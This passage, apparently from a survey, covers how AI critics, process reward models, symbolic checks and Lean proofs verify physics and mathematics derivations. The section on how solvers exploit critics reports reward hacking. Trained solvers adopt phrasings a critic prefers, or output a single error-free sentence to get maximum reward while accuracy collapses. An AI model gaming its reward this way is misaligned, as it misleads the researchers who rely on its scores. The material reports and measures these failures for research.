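$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If a derivation is certainly valid until a step with a 0.9 chance of introducing an error ($\alpha = 0.9$), its probability of being valid drops to 0.1 at that step. If the next step has a 0.8 chance of correcting the error ($\beta = 0.8$) and no chance of introducing a new one, the probability rises to 0.82. The wrong step keeps its low score even though the solution recovers. Because the last probability depends on all the earlier ones, final-answer labels can also help to train the critic. Gan and colleagues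 combined final-answer labels with only a fifth of the human-labelled data.

A model can write the labels even when the correct answer isn't known. *ScalePRM* (2025) obtains them from repeated checks by a model that doesn't see the correct answer. *SPRM* (2026) warns that such labels can inherit the biases of the model that writes them and change with the wording of the prompt. A critic trained on them may therefore learn to accept the errors that model misses.

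In May 2026, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, introduced a method that uses neither human labels nor known answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the wrong step itself. A language model then supplies the probability of each sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

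$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For example, suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.6 after step 3. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is more likely than a first error at step 1 (0.10), a first error at step 3 (0.11) or no error (0.16).

Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together, which lets the model use the earlier ones as examples. They train a process reward model to find the error positions with the highest joint score. The joint score could become very high simply because every solution had its error at the same position, so they had to correct for this. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a version trained on human labels.

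When choosing among eight solutions to each mathematics problem, the critic trained with the new method picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the version trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their critic may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, which matters more for repairing a derivation than for ranking answers. The method also relies on the original model's estimates of what is plausible, so the critic is unlikely to gain knowledge of physics that the model lacks.

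### How a critic's judgement trains a solver

In reinforcement learning, a solver writes several solutions to a problem and receives a reward for each. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every solution has a wrong final answer, a reward based only on that answer is the same for all, and the solver learns nothing. A critic can still give a higher reward to a solution that goes wrong later than the others.

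*Reason, Reward, Refine*, from July 2026, uses this idea to train small models on physics. If a solution has $n$ steps and its first error is in step $e$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{e}{n+1}$$

A solution without errors gets 1. An eight-step solution gets 2/9, or about 0.22, if the error is in step 2, and about 0.78 if it is in step 7.

The critic, GPT-4o, compares the solver's work with the correct solution to find the first error. The feedback then depends on the kind of error:

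- If the solver misread the problem, the feedback asks it to reread the conditions.
- If it used the wrong physics, the system retrieves the relevant principles and formulas.
- If it miscalculated, the system runs Python code to get the right result.

The solver writes a revised solution, which the critic also scores. Training then reinforces the revision in proportion to its reward. *Reason, Reward, Refine* reports that Llama 3.2 3B averaged 64.4% on five physics benchmarks after this training, compared with 44.8% for the original model and 44.0% after training on worked solutions alone. The result supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed, because the solver also received GPT-4o's feedback during training.

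One weakness of the formula is that the reward depends on how the solver divides its work. A four-step solution with an error in step 2 earns 0.40. If the solver splits the correct first step into five smaller ones, the same error moves to step 6 of 8 and the solution earns 0.67. The training loop also treats any solution that earns more than 0.9 as correct and skips it. This includes solutions of ten or more steps whose only error is in the last step.

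Because this critic relies on the correct solution, it may reject a valid derivation that takes a different route. The trained solver works without the critic, but a physicist who wants to check the solver's new derivations would need a different critic.

### Rewarding the physical set-up

A critic that checks only whether each step follows from the one before may reward a solver for correct reasoning about the wrong physical situation. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a ball slides along a horizontal rail before entering an electric field. The model solving it gave the two ends of the rail different heights, which made the square of a speed negative. It then set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction but left the heights wrong.

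In August 2026, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, proposed rewarding the set-up separately. The solver first describes the physical system and only then calculates. A model prepares a rubric of 8 to 12 weighted criteria for each problem, covering the reading of the diagram, the physical model, the plan and the calculation. A judge model applies the rubric, and the solver's reward is

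$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{rubric}}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the rubric lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.3 points. Removing the initial training on worked examples of physical modelling lowered it by 3.7 points, so learning to write out the set-up appears to have helped more than having a critic grade it. The paper acknowledges that the rubrics may omit valid alternative descriptions of the system.

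In October, Yang, Liu and colleagues replaced much of the judge's work with more specific checks. A language model extracts the solver's assumptions and equations from the text, and software compares them with a reference description of the problem. Another model turns the derivation into a program, and tests check whether the program obeys physical laws and responds sensibly when the inputs change. The comparison and the tests each count for 40% of the reward, and the final answer counts for 20%.

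The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on PhysReason, a benchmark of physics problems, after training with different rewards:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% |
| Final answer only | 32.8% |
| Judge without the correct solution | 37.1% |
| Judge with the correct solution | 33.2% |
| Rubric for each problem | 34.4% |
| Set-up, physical tests and final answer | 47.9% |

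The difference in the last row is partly due to initial training on solutions in a special format. Without any initial training, the new reward produced a score of 37.3%, compared with 31.4% for the judge with the correct solution. The remaining gain of about six points is better evidence for the reward itself. Surprisingly, all three solvers in the study scored slightly lower on PhysReason when their judge had seen the correct solution.

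### Checking whether the critic's complaints are real

A critic can give the right verdict for a made-up reason. If training rewards only the verdict, the critic has no incentive to find the actual error. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in competition mathematics by training a second model to check the errors the critic reports.

They began with experts, who gave each proof a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic writes a list of problems and then gives its own score $s'$. Experts also graded a sample of these critiques, and the second model learned from their grades to judge whether the complaints were real and justified the score. The critic's reward is

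$$R_{\text{critic}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1-|s'-s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required form and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating of the critique. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a critic that also gives 0.5 but invents the flaw would receive the full reward without $R_{\text{meta}}$. With $R_{\text{meta}}$ included, the critic receives no reward if the second model rates the critique 0.

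With this reward, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the ratings and part of the training reward, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning to write critiques that this model rates highly.

Shao and colleagues then used the critic to train a solver. They had noticed that a solver often declared its own proof correct even when the separate critic easily found a flaw. The solver therefore had to write a critique of its own proof, and its reward depended on both:

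$$R_{\text{solver}} = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the critic's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high only if the solver's score for its own proof matches the critic's and its critique of the proof is sound. A solver that writes a worthless proof and rates it as worthless can get a reward of 0.24, but it gets nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A good proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1.

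As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and Shao and colleagues used its new proofs to retrain the critic. This is close to Balcan and colleagues' recommendation to train the critic on the steps it will be used to check. In the last two rounds, models took over the labelling. The critic wrote many critiques of each proof, and the second model decided by majority vote which complaints were valid. A proof with no valid complaint got the label "correct", so a flawed proof entered the training data as a good one if every critique missed its errors.

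Human experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a lot of computing also contributed to that result, with 64 critiques for each candidate proof. A physics version would need experts to grade criticisms of approximations and conventions as well as of logical errors.

### How a solver exploits its critic

When a solver is rewarded for solutions that the critic accepts, training makes those solutions more likely, including wrong ones. Suppose the critic accepts the 30% of solutions that are correct and another 10% that are wrong, so the average reward is 0.40. If training changes these shares to 15% and 80%, the average reward rises to 0.95 while the solver gets half as many problems right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically when this problem, which researchers call reward hacking, can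 happen and reports the same pattern in a language model.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only the reward from a process reward model. With Skywork's process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

To find out what the solver had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

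| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, in different words | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of the 0.395 gain, so that part came from a style the critic preferred. Accuracy was still close to zero, so the remaining gain didn't mean the mathematics was right.

A process reward model from Qwen failed in a different way. It checks for wrong steps, and the solver trained with it learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so it received the maximum reward, and accuracy fell to zero. The test was severe because the solver was weak and produced few correct solutions for training to reinforce. In physics, a solver with the same incentive could learn to leave out the difficult part of an argument.

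A stronger critic can delay or reduce the problem. In medicine, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared solvers trained with a weak and a strong critic. On a separate medical benchmark, the solver trained with the weak critic peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The solver trained with the strong critic was still improving when training ended. But stronger critics are often slower, and training requires a very large number of verdicts, so *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, used a smaller model as the grader.

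How developers train the critic can also affect whether a solver learns to exploit it. Gadetsky and colleagues found that one solver exploited a critic trained on human labels in fewer than 50 training rounds, but showed no sign of exploiting an unsupervised critic throughout training. Another solver eventually exploited both. Using known answers for 10% of the training data did not reliably prevent exploitation, and the researchers could not fully explain why the unsupervised critic was more resistant to it.

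These failures are easy to see when the problems have known answers, but in research the rising reward may be the only number available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether a developer could spot a bad checker before training. The experiments used access rules for software, where a program can calculate exactly which reasons justify each decision. One flawed checker rewarded explanations for including enough reasons but did not penalise them for including irrelevant ones. The solver learned to list about eight reasons where three were enough. Its reward from that checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

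Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had given this checker pairs of explanations of known quality, and it preferred the worse one 21% of the time. This test correctly predicted that the solver would exploit the checker, though the damage varied between runs. A physics group could make similar pairs from its own derivations, for example by removing a necessary argument from one copy or adding irrelevant assumptions to it. The group should also keep some problems with known answers out of training and use a different critic to review the finished solver's work, because the solver has had thousands of chances to learn what the original critic misses.

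## Checking steps by computation and formal proof

A solver can persuade some critics by changing its wording, but this doesn't affect a program that recomputes the result. For example, recomputing the period of a pendulum can reveal errors that quicker checks miss.

For small swings, a pendulum of length $L$ has the period $T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$. Larger swings take slightly longer. Suppose a solver calculates the first correction for a pendulum released at an angle $a$, measured in radians, and gets

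$$T \approx T_0\left(1+\frac{a^2}{8}\right)$$

The correct coefficient is 1/16. A critic might check the units and then the small-angle limit, but the formula would pass both checks with any coefficient. Angles in radians have no units, so both sides are times, and the formula gives $T_0$ as $a$ goes to zero.

To test the coefficient, the critic needs the exact period:

$$\frac{T}{T_0} = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\sin^2(a/2)\,\sin^2\varphi}}$$

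At $a = 1$, or about 57 degrees, numerical integration gives 1.066. The solver's formula gives 1.125, and the correct expansion gives 1.0625.

Even the correct expansion is slightly off, because it leaves out higher powers of $a$. The critic therefore shouldn't demand an exact match. It can instead work out the coefficient from the exact period at smaller and smaller angles:

| Angle $a$ | Exact $T/T_0$ | $(T/T_0-1)/a^2$ |
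|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0663 | 0.0663 |
| 0.5 | 1.0159 | 0.0634 |
| 0.1 | 1.000625 | 0.0625 |

The last column approaches 0.0625, which is 1/16. The solver's 1/8 would be 0.125.

A symbolic check, which repeats the algebra in software, can also show where the mistake is. For small $a$, the integrand is roughly $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2(a/2)\sin^2\varphi$. The average of $\sin^2\varphi$ is 1/2 and $\sin^2(a/2)$ is about $a^2/4$, so the correction is $a^2/16$. A solver that skips the averaging gets $a^2/8$.

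| Check | An error it finds | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Units | $L$ and $g$ swapped under the square root | A wrong coefficient |
| Limiting case | A formula that doesn't give $T_0$ for small swings | A wrong coefficient in a term that vanishes in the limit |
| Numerical evaluation | A wrong coefficient or sign | An error that has no effect at the values tested |
| Symbolic recomputation | A wrong coefficient, and often the line it came from | A wrong starting equation |

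All four checks depend on the starting equation. If the question was about a uniform rod hanging from one end, but the solver's integral describes a small weight on a string of the same length, the true period is 18% shorter than the solver's answer. A critic that starts from that integral would still confirm the answer.

### A critic that runs code

The critics in Solver Agent can use computer algebra, but its developers did not measure how much this helps. In June 2025, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, tested a critic with SymPy on the harder problems of TPBench, which go up to research level. This is an early result, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. Their procedure had four stages:

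1. The solver writes 50 solutions to each problem and turns each final formula into a short program.
2. Software runs these programs on five sets of inputs and groups the solutions that give the same numbers. One solution from each group goes forward.
3. The critic, which is the same model as the solver, checks each of these solutions ten times. It divides the solution into steps, writes and runs a SymPy script for each calculation, compares the results, and then accepts or rejects the whole solution.
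4. The solution with the most acceptances wins. If several are nearly tied, the model compares them in pairs.

On average the critic divided a solution into about eight steps and ran a script for 83% of them. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two hardest levels:

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Self-grading without software | 71.4% | 27.3% |
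| Majority vote | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Critic with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Ceiling: at least one of 50 attempts is correct | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the 11 hardest problems, the critic with SymPy got six correct answers out of a possible seven. Majority vote got four, and self-grading got three, no better than a single attempt. The differences in percentages therefore reflect only a few problems. On level 4, the SymPy critic solved one problem fewer than majority vote.

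Gao and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini. Across both levels and all three models, the SymPy critic chose a correct answer in 39 of 75 cases, compared with 34 for majority vote. On 20 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% with either method. The software therefore seems to help in physics, but less than the level 5 results alone suggest.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from SymPy and how much from checking step by step. The SymPy critic checked each step, while the self-grading critic judged each solution as a whole, and the study included no critic that checked each step without software.

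### What the scripts found and missed

One of the problems concerned halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. The solver had to average a random quantity $X$ over the part of a bell curve above a cutoff $\nu$. The curve had mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the solver wrote

$$\int_\nu^\infty X\,P(X)\,dX = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\nu^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

SymPy gave the same expression with $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The critic found similar mistakes in the average of $X^2$. It also confirmed that the algebra after these mistakes was consistent, so the solver only had to correct the two integrals and carry the changes through.

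A numerical test at $\sigma = 1$ would have missed these errors, because $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ are then equal. Checking a limiting case would have revealed them in the final answer. The problem is to find how strongly the halos respond to a change in matter density. For very small $\sigma$, the response should equal a given constant $b$, but the solver's formula gives zero. Limits and numerical tests are quick, so it makes sense to run several, and to avoid special values such as 0 and 1 in the numerical tests.

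In a harder problem, about particle creation in an expanding universe, the critic rejected a wrong solution but missed its main error. The calculation depends on a point in the complex plane where a frequency vanishes. The universe expands according to one formula before a transition and another after it. The solver used the pre-transition formula to find a point that lies after the transition, and the critic confirmed this choice. The critic rejected the solution only because a later expression lacked a factor, so a solver that followed its advice would have restored the factor and kept the wrong point.

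The scripts for this problem were also weaker than they looked. One contained only comments, so it computed nothing. Another was supposed to check an integral but started from an expression for the result. A system that treats every step with a script as checked would have accepted both. It would be safer if the software confirmed that each script ran and a person read a sample to see whether the scripts test the solver's claims.

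Newer models can also write weak checks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) asked models to write short Python programs that predict whether an answer to a competition mathematics problem is correct. GPT-5.4's first programs had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 38.8 out of 100. After the model revised them over 20 rounds, using examples of their mistakes, they scored 80.1. The revised programs scored 74.8 on answers by a different solver. These programs judged whole answers, but the same approach could help with checking steps. Before relying on a check, a group can test it on derivations it already knows to be right or wrong.

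SymPy itself limits what a critic can check. According to Gao and colleagues, their critic could handle:

- the algebra of polynomials and rational functions
- standard derivatives and integrals
- residues, which physicists use to evaluate integrals in the complex plane
- approximations and limits, but only partially

The critic could not handle general tensor calculations, which general relativity requires, or advanced path integrals in quantum field theory. It sometimes counted correct steps against the solver because it could not check them. A third verdict, "not checked", would avoid this and let a physicist see which steps still need reading.

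### Errors that remain when the solver has tools

A solver can also use software while it works. PHYRD includes 43 problems that change an assumption in a published paper and ask what follows. Zhang and colleagues had five models solve them with and without tools. Four of the models could use Python with SymPy and numerical libraries, search for papers and read them, while GPT-5.6 Sol worked through its own chat interface. The table counts the wrong parts in 209 pairs of answers:

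| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Incomplete or unsupported answer | 74 | 50 |
| Invalid inference | 28 | 16 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 295 | 208 |

Calculation errors made up 56 of the 87 errors that disappeared. Neither the tools nor the larger reasoning budgets that came with them reduced the conceptual errors. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek v4 Pro each solved nine more problems completely with tools than without them, while GLM-5.2 solved one fewer.

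One of DeepSeek's conceptual errors shows why computation may not help. The problem involved three polynomials, and DeepSeek considered the case in which each pair has a root in common. It concluded that all three share a root. That is false for these polynomials:

$$Q=(1-t)(1-2t)(1-3t),\quad R=(1-t)(1-4t),\quad S=(1-2t)(1-4t)$$

$Q$ and $R$ share the root $t=1$, $Q$ and $S$ share $t=1/2$, and $R$ and $S$ share $t=1/4$, but all three have no root in common. Software that tests each pair for a common root would confirm everything DeepSeek had calculated. To find the error, a critic has to question the conclusion and look for a counterexample, which software can then confirm immediately.

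A solver that has tools may also fail to use them where it needs them. In a problem about cosmic inflation, DeepSeek had access to SymPy but left out a term when it expanded a function in two small quantities, which SymPy can do in one line. The missing term changed the solver's predictions for two numbers that cosmologists compare with observations. Such errors are a good reason to give the critic its own software even when the solver has some.

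### The checks on a new gluon formula

Physicists can also check whether a result respects the symmetries and known theorems of the theory, as any correct result must. In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues used several of these checks in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* to test a formula that an AI model had proposed. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and a scattering amplitude is the quantity from which physicists calculate the probability of a particle process. Textbook arguments suggest that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity (a spin orientation) and all the others have positive helicity.

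The argument fails if the momenta line up in a special way. This alignment is impossible for real momenta in ordinary spacetime, but it can occur with complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions. As OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) recounts, the physicists calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results for the case of one incoming and $n-1$ outgoing gluons, and guessed a formula for any $n$:

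$$A_{1\cdots n} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

Each $\mathrm{sg}$ is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta, so the amplitude is always 1, 0 or −1. An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours reaching the same formula and writing a proof.

Guevara and colleagues list five conditions that the amplitudes must meet:

| Condition | What it requires |
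|---|---|
| Cyclic symmetry | Moving the first gluon to the end of the order changes nothing |
| Reflection | Reversing the order changes the sign if $n$ is odd, and nothing if $n$ is even |
| U(1) decoupling | If one gluon takes every possible place in the order, the amplitudes add up to zero |
| Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Certain other sums over different orders are also zero |
| Soft theorem | As one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon |

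Cyclic symmetry tests little by itself here, because the formula covers only the case in which gluon 1 is incoming, and the physicists use the symmetry to extend it to the other cases. The soft theorem is a more demanding test. As the last gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for $n-1$ gluons times the factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1})$. Conservation of momentum turns the last factor of the formula into this expression, and the remaining factors give the amplitude for $n-1$ gluons.

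But the five conditions together could not establish the formula, because each would still hold if every amplitude were twice as large, or if every amplitude were zero, as the textbooks suggest. To rule out these alternatives, the physicists checked by hand that the formula solves the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams.

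These checks rely on the theory and its standard rule for handling singularities without testing either, and Guevara and colleagues note that other physicists have considered different rules for a spacetime with two time dimensions. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (August 2026) obtained the same four-gluon amplitude by a different route, starting from a calculation in a curved spacetime. That supports the four-gluon case but doesn't test the general formula.

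OpenAI calls the model's argument a "formal proof", but the published proof is written for people to read, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor the preprint mentions a proof checker such as Lean.

### What a formal proof checker adds

A true result can rest on an invalid argument, and testing the result numerically won't reveal the error. In a PHYRD problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, the product of two positive functions $d_1$ and $d_2$ always exceeds $\eta^2$. Qwen3.7-Max, working with tools, took a constant lower bound for each function and asserted that the product of these bounds also exceeds $\eta^2$. This doesn't follow. For example, if $\eta = 1$ and both functions are always at least 2, then 0.5 is a valid lower bound for each, but the product of the bounds is only 0.25. The result Qwen was trying to prove is still true, because the argument works with the functions' actual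 minimum values. Lean would reject Qwen's step and accept the repaired argument.

In April 2026, Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, reported an error of this kind in a widely cited physics paper from 2006. The paper, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel, studies a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one. The potential energy in such a theory must have a lower bound, because otherwise the fields could keep releasing energy without limit. For nonzero fields, the potential has the form

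$$V = K_0\,J_2(\vec k) + K_0^2\,J_4(\vec k)$$

Here $K_0$ is positive and measures the overall size of the fields. The vector $\vec k$, whose length is at most 1, describes how the two fields relate to each other. According to the 2006 paper, the potential has a lower bound exactly when, for every $\vec k$, either $J_4 > 0$, or $J_4 = 0$ and $J_2 \ge 0$.

The conditions do guarantee a lower bound for each $\vec k$ separately. But the bound can become lower and lower as $\vec k$ changes, so there may be no single bound for all of them. Tooby-Smith gives an example with $J_2 = k_2$ and $J_4 = (1-k_1)^2$. It meets the published conditions, since $J_4$ is zero only at $k_1 = 1$, where $k_2$ must be zero. Now take $\vec k = (\cos t, -\sin t, 0)$ for a small positive angle $t$. The lowest value of the potential is

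$$V_{\min} = -\frac{J_2^2}{4J_4} \approx -\frac{1}{t^2}$$

This is about −100 at $t = 0.1$ and −10,000 at $t = 0.01$, and it keeps falling as $t$ shrinks. A critic that tested values of $\vec k$ one at a time would find a lower bound for each. A Lean proof of the published claim would have to give one bound that works for every $\vec k$, and no such bound exists.

The corrected condition requires that $J_4$ is never negative and that there is a constant $c \ge 0$, the same for all $\vec k$, such that $J_2^2 \le 4cJ_4$ whenever $J_2$ is negative. Lean has verified both the counterexample and the corrected condition.

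Tooby-Smith had chosen the 2006 paper because it looked easy to formalise and unlikely to contain a mistake. To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, this was the first non-trivial error that formalisation had exposed in a research-level physics paper. The error probably has little practical effect, because it concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. The paper was also one of the first in physics that anyone had tried to formalise, which led Tooby-Smith to suggest that many others may contain errors. That is plausible, but one case is not enough to estimate how many. The work made no extensive use of AI, so it doesn't show how well an AI critic would use a proof checker.

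### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement expresses what the physicist meant. Suppose a solver wants to prove its pendulum formula in Lean and states that, for some constant $C$ and all small $a$,

$$\left|\frac{T}{T_0}-1-\frac{a^2}{8}\right| \le C\,a^2$$

This statement is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, even though 1/8 is the wrong coefficient. The formula is off by about $a^2/16$, and the statement allows an error of that size. With $a^4$ on the right-hand side, the statement would be false for 1/8 and true for 1/16. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not notice the difference between the two versions.

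A critic can test for this by changing the statement. If the same proof strategy also works with a coefficient of 1/3, the statement is too weak to determine the coefficient.

In physics, the assumptions need as much attention as the conclusion, because Lean cannot derive laws of nature from mathematics. *Lean4Physics* contains 200 textbook and competition problems written in Lean, with the physical laws included as assumptions. In one problem, an object moves in a circle with friction. The formal statement assumes the equations for the balance of forces, but it also assumes formulas for the friction and the normal force, which a student would have to derive from those equations. A proof of this statement can therefore skip part of the original problem.

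Wrong assumptions are more dangerous. Lean would accept a correct deduction from the wrong force law, and if two assumptions contradicted each other, it would accept a proof of any conclusion. Wrong definitions are dangerous in the same way. The solver in PHYRD that mistook a sum of frequencies for the energy could have defined the energy that way in Lean, and its proof would have passed.

For each problem in *Lean4Physics*, one expert writes the formal statement and at least two others check it. Tooby-Smith also relied on people to write and check the formal statements. A physicist who receives a Lean proof from an AI system can let Lean check the proof, but still has to read the definitions, assumptions and conclusion.

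## Measuring how many errors a critic finds

Few physicists write their derivations in Lean, so a model usually still has to check the steps. A group that relies on such a model needs to know how many errors the critic misses. To measure this, the group needs derivations whose errors it already knows.

One way to get derivations with known errors is to plant errors in correct ones. This takes little work, and the tester knows exactly how many errors the critic should find. Another way is to have experts look for natural errors, the ones a solver makes on its own, but that takes much longer. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to build Hard2Verify, or about 16 minutes for each of its 1,860 steps. Experts can also overlook an error. If the critic misses it too, the error goes uncounted and the critic's measured recall is too high. If the critic finds it, the correct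 finding is counted as a false alarm.

Planted errors can be unrealistically easy to find. In GPT-5.6-Luna's line count, the correct relation for vector lines was $2I_A + E_A = V$, which gives $I_A = (V-E_A)/2$. Suppose a tester takes a correct solution and changes only the first formula to $I_A + E_A = V$. The second formula no longer follows from it, and a critic can notice this without knowing anything about Feynman diagrams. When GPT-5.6-Luna made the same mistake itself, its formulas had no such mismatch. A tester can make planted errors more realistic by changing one step and letting the solver continue from there.

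The test also needs enough errors to estimate recall precisely. If a critic finds all 30 errors in a test, its true recall could still be as low as 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that recall is at least 99%, the critic would have to find about 300 errors without missing one.

### Judging steps or whole solutions

A tester can ask the critic for a verdict on every step, the location of the first error, or a single verdict on the whole solution. The whole-solution verdict is the easiest to get right, because a critic can reach it for the wrong reason. Suppose a five-step derivation goes wrong at step 3, but the critic accepts step 3 and objects to step 5, which is fine. The critic correctly judges the whole solution to be wrong but misses the error, so a solver that follows its advice would change a correct step and keep the wrong one.

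Scoring a critic's verdict on every step can be misleading too. In Hard2Verify, a step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. If the only mistake in a ten-step proof is at step 2 and every later step relies on it, nine steps count as wrong. A critic that accepts step 2 and rejects the other eight finds 89% of the wrong steps but misses the mistake itself. For a critic that has to guide repairs, it is more useful to measure whether it locates the first error.

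### What an acceptance is worth

A physicist who receives an accepted solution wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This depends on the critic and also on how many of the solutions were wrong to begin with. Let $q$ be the share of wrong solutions in the pool, $r$ the critic's recall and $f$ the share of correct solutions it rejects. Then

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-q)(1-f)}{(1-q)(1-f)+q(1-r)}$$

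The table applies this to a hypothetical critic that finds 80% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones. It reads 1,000 solutions each time:

| Wrong solutions in the pool | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 855 | 10 | 99% |
| 200 | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 800 | 180 | 160 | 53% |
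| 950 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The critic is equally good in every row. On exercises that the solver nearly always gets right, an accepted solution is very likely to be correct, but an unchecked one is almost as likely to be. Most accepted solutions are wrong when the solver nearly always gets the problems wrong. Therefore, if 95% of accepted solutions were correct in a test, the percentage may be very different on another set of problems. Recall and the false alarm rate change less between sets, although they may also get worse as the problems get harder.

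### When the answer key is wrong

All of these numbers depend on labels that say which solutions are correct, and in physics the labels are often wrong. In September 2026, a team led from Yale published a large audit of them. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, collected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' automatic graders had rejected 250 of the answers, and physicists reviewed those 250:

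| Benchmark | Faulty question or answer key | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (expert-written questions) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench (up to olympiad level) | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate problems) | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, or 5%, were due to an error by the model.

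Most of the grader faults come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare formulas by fixed rules. In one PHYBench problem, the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$ is $\sqrt{6}P/18$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which is equal, and the grader gave it no credit. A model that judges whether two answers are equivalent can avoid many of these faults. UGPhysics uses such a model as a backup, and only 3 of its 22 rejections were grader faults.

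A better grader does not help when the question or the answer key is wrong. One problem asked how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gave no distance or speed. In another, the key's algebra was correct, but an arithmetic mistake in the last line gave $-\sqrt{2}$ instead of $2-\sqrt{2}$. Such faults are also common in harder material. Ansari and colleagues checked 56 research-level challenges from the CritPt benchmark, whether or not a model had failed them, and found faults in 21. One asked for the energy of a system of spins without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

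These faults would badly distort a test of a critic. A perfect critic would reject only the 12 wrong answers among the 250. Scored against the original graders' judgments, it would seem to have missed 238 of 250 errors.

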